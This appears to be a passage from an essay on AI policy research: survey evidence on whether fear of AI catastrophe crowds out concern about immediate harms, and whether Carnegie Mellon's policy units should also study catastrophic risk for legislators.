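The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42, which disappeared in the larger June study. Participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to argue that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The February rise in concern about immediate harm fits that view, but the evidence for it was weaker in June.

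These experiments can't show what happens to funding or to legislators' time. Participants read a few headlines once, and rating one danger highly didn't limit how highly they could rate another. A Senate subcommittee that can hold 12 hearings a year would have only nine left after holding three on biological weapons, even if every senator cared as much as before about biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the study doesn't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could start to answer them by comparing hearing schedules and research grants from before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

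Some people who worry about catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that present harms take money and time that should go to preventing something much worse. The distraction test in these experiments doesn't address this, because it measured only whether fear of catastrophe reduced concern about immediate harms. Present harms may also bring people into the debate. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages covered closer problems, such as lost jobs and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action.

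Public concern about jobs could therefore help pass a law that also covers catastrophic risk, but only if someone drafts provisions for that risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes proposals from June that included both mandatory tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and wage insurance and a larger safety net. A legislator who took up only the wage insurance would address many voters' main worry but not the risk of a model helping someone make a virus.

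### The case for specializing

A policy school doesn't have to study everything. An economist at Heinz College could spend years learning to test models for hidden aims and still be worse at it than many doctoral students in computer science. That economist may already know how to get and use unemployment records from a state office. If the Block Center copied the university's security researchers, Carnegie Mellon might get two mediocre security groups and lose a good source of advice on jobs.

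This is a good reason for the units to keep using the methods they know, but a weaker reason to avoid studying catastrophic risk. Many of the unanswered questions about frontier models are about institutions. Who could legally order a company to stop a training run? How would a regulator hire people whom AI companies can pay several times as much? Who compensates the victims if a stolen model causes a disaster? A lawyer or an economist is better prepared to answer these questions than someone who trains models.

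Legislators may also mistake a specialist's agenda for a complete account of the risks. The Block Center's 2025 memo had a section on "safe and responsible AI", and a congressional staff member could reasonably have assumed that it covered the main dangers. Nobody has tested whether staff members read such memos this way. The center could easily make this mistake less likely by listing in each memo the dangers it leaves out and naming someone at the university who studies them.

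This danger was probably greater in 2023 than it is now. By the end of 2026, members of Congress were hearing about catastrophic risk from the heads of the largest AI companies, who were also proposing the rules. Legislators lack advice from people who don't sell the models. Carnegie Mellon isn't completely independent, since Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, but most of its policy researchers have much less at stake than Amodei does. They could tell the new Congress whether a 60-day wait would be long enough to test a model properly, and how a company might get around it.
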